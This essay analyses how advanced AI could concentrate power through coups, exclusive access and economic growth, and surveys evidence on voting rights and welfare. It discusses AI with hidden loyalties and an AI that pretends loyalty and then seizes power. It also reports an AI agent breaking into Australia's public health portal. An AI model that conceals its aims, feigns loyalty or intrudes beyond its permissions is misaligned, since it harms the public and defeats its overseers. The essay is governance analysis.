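One way this could happen is that governments or armies use AI that obeys a single leader. Human soldiers sometimes refuse illegal orders, which has been an important check on power. A president might ask for obedient machines without planning a coup, since heads of state often command the army anyway and would find such machines convenient. It is also hard to specify when an AI system should refuse an order, for example when two authorities disagree about what the law requires. In a war, a government might deploy the machines before anyone had settled this. Only part of the army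 would need to be machines, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces stayed out of the way.

AI could also have a hidden loyalty, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but so far the deception is basic and easy to discover, and it would be very difficult to give a leading model a hidden loyalty without colleagues noticing. Davidson and his co-authors expect this to become easier once AI does most AI development, because fewer people would be watching. Detection methods should also improve, so this seems the most speculative part of their argument.

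The remaining danger is exclusive access, in which a few people have AI far better than anyone else's. Rising costs could leave fewer companies able to compete, or a government could merge the companies into one project for security reasons. Access could also narrow within a company. Many employees now use its best models because their research requires it, but if AI replaced those employees, only a few executives might still have access. Exclusive access would also make hidden loyalties harder to find, since outside inspectors would have to rely on weaker AI.

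People who run AI companies take this possibility seriously. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026) describes an internal briefing in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set out three possible futures. In one, a developer builds AI that improves itself, gains overwhelming economic power and uses that power to deprive rivals of hardware. Altman called that outcome "terrible" and reportedly prefers international oversight, but he also told staff that OpenAI must not fall behind.

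### How the same lead could become a larger gap

Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another in AI development for the last couple of years. She argues that this would be much less reassuring if AI greatly accelerated AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean far more progress.

Suppose a company is three months ahead of its only rival, and its rate of progress starts to double every quarter. The rival follows the same path three months later. The table measures progress in months of work at today's pace.

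| Period | Leader's speed, relative to today | Leader's total progress | Rival's total progress | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| First quarter | 2 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Second quarter | 4 | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| Third quarter | 8 | 45 | 21 | 24 |
| Fourth quarter | 16 | 93 | 45 | 48 |

After a year, the rival is still three months behind on the calendar, but the gap is now worth four years of progress at today's pace. In general, the gap equals everything the leader has achieved in the last three months:

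$$\text{gap}(t) = \int_{t-3}^{t} s(u)\,du$$

Here t is the time in months and s(u) is the leader's speed at time u, relative to today's.

The numbers are invented, and a gap of this kind can shrink as fast as it grew. If the leader's speed fell back to today's level in the fifth quarter, the rival would finish that quarter only three months of progress behind. Research might slow like this if good ideas became harder to find or experiments needed more computing power than anyone had. The rival also reaches any given level three months after the leader, so the leader gains lasting power only by doing something in those three months that the rival can't undo. Forethought mentions sabotage, buying up chips and lobbying for restrictions on competitors.

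Cotra thinks that if the gap is large enough, the police and the army might have to rely on the leading company's AI to protect them from that same AI. The company could also keep its best systems to itself and use them to develop weapons that threaten the American military. She says both possibilities depend heavily on how quickly AI improves once it takes over the research.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

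A country might come to dominate others without attacking anyone if its economy grew much faster than theirs. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns even 1%. The next table shows how long it would take to change this if the rest of the world grew at 3% a year.

| Leader's yearly growth | Country rises from 25% to half of world output | Country rises from 25% to 90% | Company rises from 1% to half |
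|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 years | 50 years | 70 years |
| 30% | 5 years | 14 years | 20 years |
| 100% | under 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |

Some economies, notably China's, have grown 10% a year, but no large economy has sustained 30%, let alone 100%. The faster rates assume that robots can build more robots with little human help, as in the full automation that Trammell and Patel describe. If they could, a country with most of the world's output could outspend all the others on weapons. Forethought therefore warns that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give its leaders control over the whole world. A separate post, *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), suggests that seizing the United States, or whichever country leads in AI, might be the best first step for anyone with that goal.

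Other countries would have several years to react in most of these cases. They could buy AI and grow faster themselves, or refuse to sell the leader what it needs. The United States, for example, gets most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. Countries with nuclear weapons could deter a much richer opponent, unless AI gave that opponent a way to defeat those weapons. The argument is therefore much more worrying if growth reaches 100% a year than if it reaches 10%.

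If other countries' share of world output shrank, they could lose control over their own policies, as China lost control of its tariffs in the nineteenth century. The smaller share would not by itself make them poorer.

### A 23% chance?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay for Forethought's newsletter, the forum user nonplus (2026) estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century, and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

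More than half of the 23% comes from routes that involve a head of government. The two largest of these routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government, which can notice the threat and has the means to stop it.

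These numbers are mostly judgment. The essay combines gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are also gut estimates, though more detailed ones, and the ranges are wide. Models that multiply the chances of several steps are also very sensitive to their inputs. If a takeover requires four steps and each has a 50% chance, the total is about 6%, but if each has a 70% chance, it is 24%. Either set of guesses could easily seem reasonable, and there is no past case of superintelligence to check them against.

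The total also depends on the two assumptions. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both hold should put the risk from these routes at only about 12%, plus whatever risk remains if an assumption fails. But the threshold of 25 people is very strict. It would exclude a world that 10,000 owners of AI ran for their own benefit, even though nearly everyone would have lost their influence. The ranking of the routes seems more useful than the total, because it rests on a claim about governments and companies that recent events can partly test.

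### What governments can do to AI companies

The American government has shown it can seriously damage a leading AI company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company later wanted assurances that nobody would use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. After talks failed, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, which restricts the military and its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work.

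On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and accepted the Pentagon's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to the New York Post's *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story. But a federal judge in San Francisco had limited the government's power in August by striking down a parallel designation under a different law, ruling that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on the company.

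The US government can also cut off access to a model. In June 2026, Gunitsky writes, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. Anthropic switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on June 30. A company that has to obey such an order is not close to overpowering the state.

These cases support the low estimate for company leaders, at least while governments have stronger forces than companies do. They can't show what would happen if a company had AI that could defeat those forces. They also make the other main danger look worse, because the leverage that lets the state restrain company leaders could also help a president who wanted to use AI against citizens. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for insisting on limits that would get in the way of such a president. In a comment on Cotra's essay, a reader called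 Linch predicts that the government will partly or fully nationalize AI companies, which could give the executive branch control over what their models learn to obey.

Governments may also choose not to use their power. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a White House lunch on September 29, 2026, where executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment to internal controls. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. A government that relies on such commitments may not know when a company has become dangerous.

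### Models that companies keep to themselves

Outsiders judge the race between AI companies mostly by the models they can use. But *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. In one publicly known case, an Anthropic mathematician used such a model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years.

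When a company keeps its models internal, it creates the kind of gap that Cotra describes, but between itself and everyone else. In the earlier example, a three-month delay before release would leave the public four years of progress behind by the fourth quarter. Some employees now want to reserve future models for internal use permanently.

But the report is not evidence that anyone is close to taking over. Both companies have such models, so neither obviously has exclusive access to the most advanced AI. They are also holding the models back because they have struggled to control them in internal tests. An executive who can't get a model to follow a safety rule can't rely on its loyalty in a coup either. Someone could still attempt one, and Forethought considers a case in which a person seizes power with AI that only pretends to be loyal, then loses that power to the AI.

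### Would the proposed safeguards work?

To prevent exclusive access, Cotra proposes making companies sell outsiders any model they use internally. This would end the delay before release, and it could narrow the gap between companies if rivals were free to use the purchased model in their own research. But access to the same model wouldn't give everyone equal power, because a company with huge data centers could run a million copies while most customers could afford only a few. The rule would also force companies to either release models they consider too dangerous to release or stop using them.

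Forethought suggests a more selective version, in which most capabilities would go to the public, but tools for finding security flaws would go first to the people who protect important computer systems. Military capabilities would stay secret, and several government bodies would oversee them. For the most dangerous models, this seems better than Cotra's rule, because a few independent inspectors could still notice an executive misusing them. It does less for ordinary people, who would have to trust the inspectors.

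Some people argue that a single trustworthy group should control the strongest AI, because otherwise terrorists could use it to make cheap and devastating weapons. The 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, whose author works on AI safety, rejects this, arguing that governments have often used real threats to justify taking away freedoms, and that the United States has done well because of its checks and balances rather than the virtue of its presidents. That is a good reason to distrust a monopoly, but it leaves open how to keep terrorists from getting the weapons. Some restrictions on access are probably unavoidable, and how many independent people control them matters more than whether they exist.

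As another safeguard, Cotra wants companies to train AI to obey the law rather than its owner, with internal controls that stop a chief executive from secretly changing this. If it worked, military robots would refuse to join a coup, as many human soldiers would. Current models are not reliable enough for this. *The Dictatorship Eval* tested how leading models respond to authoritarian requests, and found that some refused direct requests but none refused consistently.

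Better training might fix that, but the law is often unclear in a constitutional crisis, and a ruler who controls the legislature can change it. In an autocracy, AI that obeyed the law would mostly obey the ruler, so this safeguard would do almost nothing to stop an autocracy from overtaking the democracies. Even in democracies, armies may resist the safeguard. The appeals court took seriously the Pentagon's fear that AI might stop working in the middle of an operation, and a robot that judges the legality of its orders would raise the same fear.

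Both of Cotra's rules require someone outside the company to check compliance. Forethought would give independent auditors access to a model's inner workings and training data so that they can look for hidden loyalties. This should be feasible while auditors understand the technology about as well as the developers do. It becomes much harder once the developers understand it far better, so the checks would have to start before they seem urgent.

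In an interview with the podcast host Qureshi, Hadshar also proposed giving several branches of government the best AI. This addresses the danger from a head of government more directly than the other rules do. Legislators could use AI to spot abuses of power and judges could use it to reach decisions faster, so a president would have less of an advantage over them. But legislatures and courts don't command soldiers. If the army's machines obeyed only the president, judges with excellent AI could still issue rulings that nobody would enforce. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

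Another way to limit the power of any one company is to keep several companies' AI equally advanced. Cotra is wary of this because a tighter race would leave developers less time to make their AI safe, and because governments can't precisely control how far apart competitors are.

### Not building superintelligence yet

Some people would avoid these problems by not building superintelligence until it can be done safely. Nate Sharpe, a reader of Cotra's essay, asks why companies shouldn't stop before AI matches people at AI research, since the dangerous gaps would open after that. Mills found that some employees at the companies think the training of new models should end altogether.

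A delay would address the cause of a sudden gap, whereas the other safeguards are meant to limit its effects. It would also give governments time to set up audits and decide whose orders military AI should follow. But it is hard to know where to stop, because AI well short of superintelligence might be enough to replace soldiers and officials. A ban that applied only to superintelligence could therefore come too late to prevent a coup.

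A ban would also have to cover every country that could build such AI, and somebody would need the power to enforce it. An agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, which Altman reportedly favors as a model for oversight, could enforce the ban without giving one government or company control of the technology. If only the democracies stopped, an autocracy would be more likely to overtake them, which is one of the two most likely routes in the November estimates.

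## What happens to people and countries that only use AI, or refuse it?

Few people or countries will ever build advanced AI, so most can hope to keep their influence only by using it well or by restricting those who build it. History suggests that countries can do very well by adopting a technology widely, but that history is less reassuring when someone else can switch the technology off. People who refuse AI seem to have lost little so far, and Americans who object to AI data centers won nearly every local vote on them in November 2026.

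### Ding's case for diffusion

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power mainly by spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, throughout their economies. Inventing these technologies or dominating the industries that make them matters less. General-purpose technologies take decades to raise productivity because firms have to reorganize around them and need engineers who can adapt them to each use. Ding calls the schools, training and professional standards that produce such engineers "skill infrastructure".

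The rival theory is that a country rises by dominating new, fast-growing industries and collecting high profits before others catch up. Ding compares the two theories in three periods:

- **Britain's early industrialization.** The rival theory gives most of the credit to cotton. Ding gives it to iron machinery, which spread through many trades. France had excellent scientists and elite engineering schools, but Britain had more mechanics who could install machines and keep them running.
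- **The late nineteenth century.** Germany led in chemicals and made most of the world's synthetic dyes. The United States nevertheless became the leading economy, which Ding explains by the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, and by colleges that trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.
- **The late twentieth century.** Japanese companies made about half of the world's semiconductors by the late 1980s, and many Americans expected Japan to overtake them. Ding argues that it failed to because computers spread more widely through the American economy, helped by the growth of computer science as a university subject.

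He expects AI to follow the same pattern, and thinks the United States is better placed than China because it is more likely to have AI specialists throughout its economy.

Ding has only three cases, and other causes contributed to some of them, such as the crash of Japan's property and stock markets around 1990. The winners were also large producers of the technology they adopted. Britain built its own steam engines, and the United States built its own machine tools. The cases are therefore good evidence that leading an industry isn't enough, but weaker evidence that a country can rely on foreign builders. Meiji Japan is a better precedent for a late adopter, and it built its own factories and shipyards as soon as it could.

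### Access that someone else controls

Users of the leading AI models mostly rent them, unlike a factory that buys a lathe and keeps it even if the seller turns hostile. The models run on computers that the builder controls, so the builder can raise the price or end the service. Its government can also order it to, as the American government briefly did to Anthropic in June 2026.

Builders can also reserve some abilities for selected customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two versions of the same model. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organizations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The difference hardly matters to a law firm, but a foreign government that wants to find the flaws in its power grid before an attacker does may need abilities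 that Fable's safeguards block, and would then need an American company's approval. Users fall further behind when builders keep a model entirely to themselves.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the main alternative to closed ones. The best are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Imas told the podcast host Patel that if this gap stays at six to nine months, everyone will have access to AGI within that time after it first appears. Nobody can take back a model that a user has downloaded, but the user still needs chips to run it. Cotra also argues that a few months could be a very large gap if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

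Access to new open models also depends on their developers' governments. In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. Today's open models would remain available, but the Chinese government would have more say over future ones. A country that adopted Chinese open models to avoid relying on American companies could come to depend on Beijing for new versions.

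How much users benefit from AI also depends on what builders can charge. Imas contrasts electricity with social media. Electric utilities are often monopolies, but most of the benefit of electricity went to the people and firms that used it, whereas social media platforms kept much of the value they created. American states usually regulate what utilities charge, which is probably part of the reason. No similar regulation limits the price of AI, but competition does, and open models should keep prices down for tasks that don't need the latest model.

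Countries that only use AI also have little say in the rules. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July 2026 to set up their own standards body, which would define how companies report incidents. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's public health portal, but it didn't tell the Australian government until September 10, through a public mailbox. Australia is a rich American ally, so a poorer country could hardly expect to be told sooner.

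### The technology treadmill

Users may not keep what they gain from a technology, even if their access to it is secure. In *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane described a "treadmill" that kept American farmers adopting new methods without getting much richer. Suppose every farmer produces a unit of grain for 10, including normal pay for the farmer's own work, and sells it for 10. A new machine cuts the cost to 7.

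| Stage | Price | Adopter's extra profit per unit | Non-adopter's extra profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the machine | 10 | – | 0 |
| A few farmers have it | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Most farmers have it | 7.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| All remaining farmers have it | 7 | 0 | – |

The first adopters earn an extra 3 per unit, because they produce too little to affect the price. As others copy them, output grows and the price falls to 7.5. A farmer whose cost is still 10 now loses 2.5 on every unit and will eventually have to adopt the machine or sell the farm, often to an early adopter with money to spare. Once competition pushes the price down to 7, farmers who use the machine earn nothing extra from it, and buyers of grain get the whole saving.

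This assumes several companies sell the machine. A single seller could charge farmers almost the entire saving of 3, leaving their costs near 10 and the price of grain almost unchanged. Whether AI's benefits reach the public therefore depends on competition among AI builders as well as among the firms that use AI.

The treadmill applies to firms that sell much the same product as their rivals, such as software contractors or call centers. It applies less well to a firm whose customers care how the work is done. A furniture maker who keeps to hand tools can survive if buyers will pay 10 for a handmade chair when a factory chair costs 7.

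The argument that competition will drive out those who refuse AI mostly fails for individuals, because they are buyers as well as producers. A retiree who has never used a farm machine still gets cheaper bread, and she can't go bankrupt by refusing to use AI. A firm that loses money for long enough ceases to exist, but a person who loses a job still has a vote, legal rights and perhaps a pension. The Amish show how far people can go in refusing technology, although they also own land and sell to outsiders.

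The more people depend on selling their work, the more they are on the treadmill. A freelance writer is in nearly the same position as Cochrane's farmer. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2023), Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that after ChatGPT appeared, the monthly earnings of writers and editors on the freelance platform Upwork fell by about 5% relative to those of freelancers in less affected fields.

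Political rivals also have to keep adopting new technology just to keep up with each other. Schneier's *Is AI Good for Democracy?* describes a 2017 case in which an American regulator asked for public comments on internet rules. Broadband companies orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against regulation, and a 19-year-old student sent millions in favor. By one 2025 estimate, people used AI to help write a fifth of submissions to the federal consumer finance agency, and agencies are starting to use AI to read what they receive. Schneier thinks any advantage will usually be temporary, while the companies that sell the AI profit whoever is ahead.

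Refusing AI puts people at a disadvantage in the contest for political influence, whereas a retiree who refuses to use farm machines still gets cheaper bread from other people's machines. When an official receives a million polished letters written with AI, the official has less time for the one the retiree wrote herself. Her vote is safer, because AI can't give other people extra ballots.

### What refusing has cost so far

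Most American businesses still do not use AI, so few prices can have fallen enough to drive them out of business. A quarter of businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), though the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily.

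The best direct evidence about workers comes from a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should be useful, including accountants, journalists and software developers, and matched their answers to official pay records. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time on average. Their earnings did not grow measurably faster than those of non-users, and the data ruled out an average effect larger than about 1%.

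So these workers lost almost nothing by refusing a chatbot. But the data end in 2024, when AI mostly answered questions and drafted text, and they can't show what workers would lose by refusing AI that finishes a day's work by itself. Denmark also has strong unions, which may keep pay more equal there than elsewhere.

Besides the reasons they give in surveys, people may avoid AI at work to protect their reputation. In *Evidence of a Social Evaluation Penalty for Using AI* (2025), Reif, Larrick and Soll report experiments in which people judged employees who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other kinds of help. If that attitude fades as more people use AI, those who refuse it will be worse off than they are now, because they will still work more slowly but will no longer be thought more diligent and competent.

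### Could poor countries still catch up?

The countries that use AI most are not always the ones that build it. Microsoft estimated that 64% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 61% in Singapore used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28% in the United States. The gap in AI use between the Global North and the poorer Global South grew from 10.6 percentage points in that period to 12.1 in the first quarter of 2026.

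Computing capacity is much more concentrated than AI use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify was in the United States, and about 15% was in China. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world total, so the shares are rough. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) found that only a little over 30 countries had public cloud data centers with AI chips.

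*The New Era of Unconditional Convergence* (Patel, Subramanian and Sandefur, 2021) found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones since the mid-1990s, though slowly. The main cause was faster growth in developing countries rather than a slowdown in rich ones.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from global trade. These countries mostly export natural resources or the products of cheap labor, and AI may reduce the need for both. In one of their models, advanced economies combine imported resources with skilled labor, and resource exporters and skilled workers each receive a share of the output. Suppose resource exporters get 30% of a world output of 100. If a new technology raises output to 120 but cuts their share to 20%, their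 income falls from 30 to 24.

Everyone could still be better off if the winners gave the exporters more than 6 of their gains. A government can tax winners to make such transfers within its own country, but Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do so between countries, and that governments care mainly about their own citizens. They also stress how uncertain the effects are, and they expect some countries, such as China, to have developed enough to be among the winners.

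Full automation would remove a more basic reason for catching up. While labor is still the bottleneck that Trammell and Patel describe, a machine is worth more where there are many workers and few machines. A standard model compares this with an economy in which machines work alone:

$$\text{today: } y = k^{1/3},\quad r = \tfrac{1}{3}k^{-2/3} \qquad\qquad \text{full automation: } y = Ak,\quad r = A$$

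If a rich country had 27 times as many machines per person as a poor one, its income per person today would be only 3 times as high. A new machine would earn 9 times as much in the poor country, so investors would have a strong reason to build there. Under full automation, each machine would produce the same amount by itself, so a new machine would earn the same in both countries, and the rich country's income per person would be 27 times as high.

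The poor country could then catch up only by saving more. If machines earned 30% a year and the rich country saved 20% of its income, its economy would grow 6% a year. A poor country that saved 30% would grow 9% a year and would need almost 120 years to close the gap.

The actual difference in returns today is much smaller than ninefold, because poor countries also have worse roads, less reliable courts and older technology. This means they can also catch up by copying better methods, and AI might make that easier. Imas gave Patel the example of mobile banking, which is more common in Nigeria than in Germany because Nigerians went straight to it. If open models stay nearly as good as the best ones, poor countries might similarly get excellent medical advice or engineering help without first building the institutions that rich countries needed. This could make their people much better off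 even if the income gap grew.

Trammell would prioritize buying shares in the companies that gain from AI, either through a national fund or by subsidizing citizens' purchases. High returns would make small savings matter a lot. At 30% a year, $100 per person would grow to about $19,000 in 20 years. He would also train people to use AI, which is worthwhile if AGI takes longer to arrive. Patel is less hopeful about training, because poor schools are one reason many countries are poor.

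A country that doesn't build AI could own shares in a company that does, but a small stake wouldn't give it much influence over the company. Its ownership would also depend on another country's law. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze around $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most observers would recognize that these governments could do the same to a country that used its AI income in ways they disliked.

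### Opponents at the ballot box

In the United States, people who neither build nor own AI can still obstruct those who do. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against the data centers in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review of industrial projects, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

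Voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a data center ban in the city charter, and voters in Piqua, Ohio, removed the mayor and two city commissioners for supporting a $1 billion Meta data center. Ruddock (2026) writes in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that charter amendments backed by a local campaign passed in all ten Ohio cities and villages that voted on them.

More than half of the ballot measures on data centers began as citizens' initiatives (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so they came disproportionately from places where opponents were already organized. But opposition was also broad. In an NBC exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community.

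Voters mostly objected to local harms, such as higher electricity bills and pollution, and many of them may use chatbots every day. The results are therefore weak evidence of what they think of AI itself, but they do show that builders need land and electricity, and that local people have leverage over both. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centers have about 45% of planned American capacity. Texas, where builders are working on a huge site mainly for Anthropic, elected a governor who wants to stop new projects until the state passes stricter laws. Her defeated opponent had already told regulators in September to halt permits.

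This leverage has limits, because companies can build in friendlier states or abroad. A shortage of new data centers could even strengthen companies that already have data centers, by making their computing power more valuable. A town can also refuse a data center and still have no say over what the models do or who gets the profits.

### Money against votes

By September, AI companies and their investors had spent over $180 million on the same elections by giving to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). A super PAC is a committee that can spend unlimited money on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

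The AI industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, whose largest donors include OpenAI's president and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation, while Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

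The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written a state AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety. It is hard to tell whether the spending for or against him worked.

These defeats are weaker evidence of voters' power than they appear. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats, where its candidates would probably have won anyway. Such spending may still make the winners more willing to listen to its funders. Campaign Legal Center notes that industries keep lobbying once their candidates are in office, when details matter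 and few voters are watching.

What voters can achieve also depends on how capable their government is. Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* warns that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than the private sector, which could leave it unable to oversee companies or respond to a crisis. Unlike businesses on Cochrane's treadmill, public agencies don't lose customers to competitors when they fall behind, so they can stay behind for a long time. But rushing could also backfire, for instance if an agency came to rely on AI that someone else could use to influence its decisions. Forethought therefore recommends that agencies hire technical experts and modernize their computer systems before an emergency forces them to rush.

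Some controls on AI require little technical expertise or access to AI systems. A town can enforce a ban on data centers without using any AI, because people can see whether a company is building one. But checking whose instructions a model has learned to follow takes experts and access that few governments have today.

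## Are people better off when they have political power?

Groups that gained the vote have often received more from government afterwards, and in some cases their children became healthier. This supports premise 5 of the argument, that a person's welfare depends on political influence. The evidence from comparisons between countries is weaker. Democracy seems to make countries somewhat richer, but researchers disagree about whether it helps the poor. Citizens of several Gulf monarchies also live very well with almost no say in who governs them.

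### Why changes in voting rights are useful

People in democracies tend to be richer and live longer than people in dictatorships, but this is weak evidence that political power makes them better off. Norway and Chad, for example, differ in schools, climate, neighbors and history as well as elections. Wealth may also help democracies survive, which would produce a correlation even if voting didn't benefit anyone.

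Researchers can learn more by studying one country where some people gained the vote before others. If child deaths fall in a state just after women there start voting, but not in states where women still can't vote, national economic growth and a new medicine are unlikely explanations. Another local change could have happened at the same time, so these studies depend on precise timing.

### Women's suffrage and child deaths

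Women in Wyoming could vote from 1869, and 29 of the 48 American states had given women at least some voting rights before the Nineteenth Amendment extended the vote to women nationwide in 1920. In *Women's Preferences and Child Survival in American History*, Miller (2006) compared the dates of these laws with death records from 1900 to 1936. He looked for sudden breaks in each state's trend, after removing changes that affected the whole country.

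Deaths among children aged 1 to 19 fell by 8–15% when women gained the vote. Diphtheria deaths fell by 24% and meningitis deaths by 23%, while deaths from most other causes hardly changed. Parents could help prevent both diseases with better hygiene, and health departments sent people door to door to teach it. The published version of *Women's Suffrage, Political Responsiveness, and Child Survival in American History* (Miller, 2008) links these campaigns to large, sudden increases in local public health spending. Miller's draft put the increase at about 20%, but Kose, Kuka and Shenhav (2018) give 36% as the established figure.

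Politicians apparently acted before they knew how women would vote. In 1921 Congress passed the Sheppard-Towner Act, which gave the federal Children's Bureau more than $1 million a year for work on child health. One historian Miller quotes thinks members of Congress passed it mainly because they feared women would punish them at the polls.

The main weakness is incomplete death records. Only ten states kept adequate ones in 1900, and not all 48 did until 1933. There were also no annual counts of each state's children, so Miller had to study the number of deaths, adjusted for each state's trend, instead of death rates. States might also have adopted women's suffrage when they were about to improve public health anyway. Two of his checks make this less likely. Deaths did not start falling unusually fast before the laws passed, and the effect was similar in states that gave women the vote only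 because the Nineteenth Amendment forced them to.

Women's suffrage had no measurable effect on deaths among infants under one, and it accounts for only about a tenth of the fall in child mortality between 1900 and 1930. Most of that fall would probably have happened without it, but women's votes seem to have brought the benefits of bacteriology to more children sooner.

### Voting machines in Brazil

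Brazil gave some of its citizens more political power almost by accident. Until 1994, voters had to write a candidate's name or five-digit number on a paper ballot, although 23% of adults could not read or write a simple note. In São Paulo, 1,265 people ran for the state legislature in 1998. Where voters still used paper ballots that year, nearly a quarter of the votes for state legislatures were blank or invalid.

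Election officials then introduced a machine with a keypad like a telephone's. It showed the candidate's photograph and warned voters who had typed an invalid number. The officials mainly wanted to count votes faster, and the machine's chief designer later called the fall in spoiled votes a surprise.

In 1998, Brazil didn't have enough electronic voting machines for every municipality, so only those with more than 40,500 registered voters got them. *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (Fujiwara, 2015) compares municipalities just above and below this cutoff, which were otherwise very similar. The machines raised the share of valid votes by about 12 percentage points, with an increase of about 15 points where illiteracy was high and 9 where it was lower. In 1994 and 2002, when all municipalities used the same voting method, there was no gap at the cutoff.

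State governments pay for much of Brazil's public health care, so Fujiwara had to compare states to measure the effect of the extra votes. Suppose 70% of the voters in one state live in municipalities above the cutoff, compared with 30% in another.

| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Voters who switched to machines in 1998 | 70% | 30% |
| Voters who switched in 2002 | 30% | 70% |
| Health spending should grow faster | After the 1998 election | After the 2002 election |

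Fujiwara estimates that a complete switch to voting machines raised health care's share of state budgets by 3.4 percentage points and increased health spending by 34% over eight years. Among mothers who had not finished primary school, the share with at least seven prenatal visits rose by 7 percentage points, and the share of babies born weighing under 2.5 kilograms fell by half a percentage point, from an average of about 7.7%. Better-educated mothers saw no such change.

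The comparison at the cutoff is very convincing, but it only shows that more votes counted. The health results depend on 27 states, counting the Federal District as one. Something else could in principle have raised spending in one group of states after 1998 and in the other after 2002, though it would have had to change direction exactly at the elections. The improvement in birth weight is small, and Fujiwara doesn't follow the babies into later life.

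Who holds office may matter as well as who votes. In *Increases In Women's Political Representation Associated With Reductions In Child Mortality*, Hessel, González Jaramillo and colleagues (2020) found that deaths of children under five fell in Brazilian municipalities that elected a female mayor. This evidence is weaker, because a town that starts electing women may be changing in other ways.

### Black voters in the American South

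Southern states took the vote from most Black men around 1900 and had to restore it in 1965, so researchers can study the effects of both losing and regaining it.

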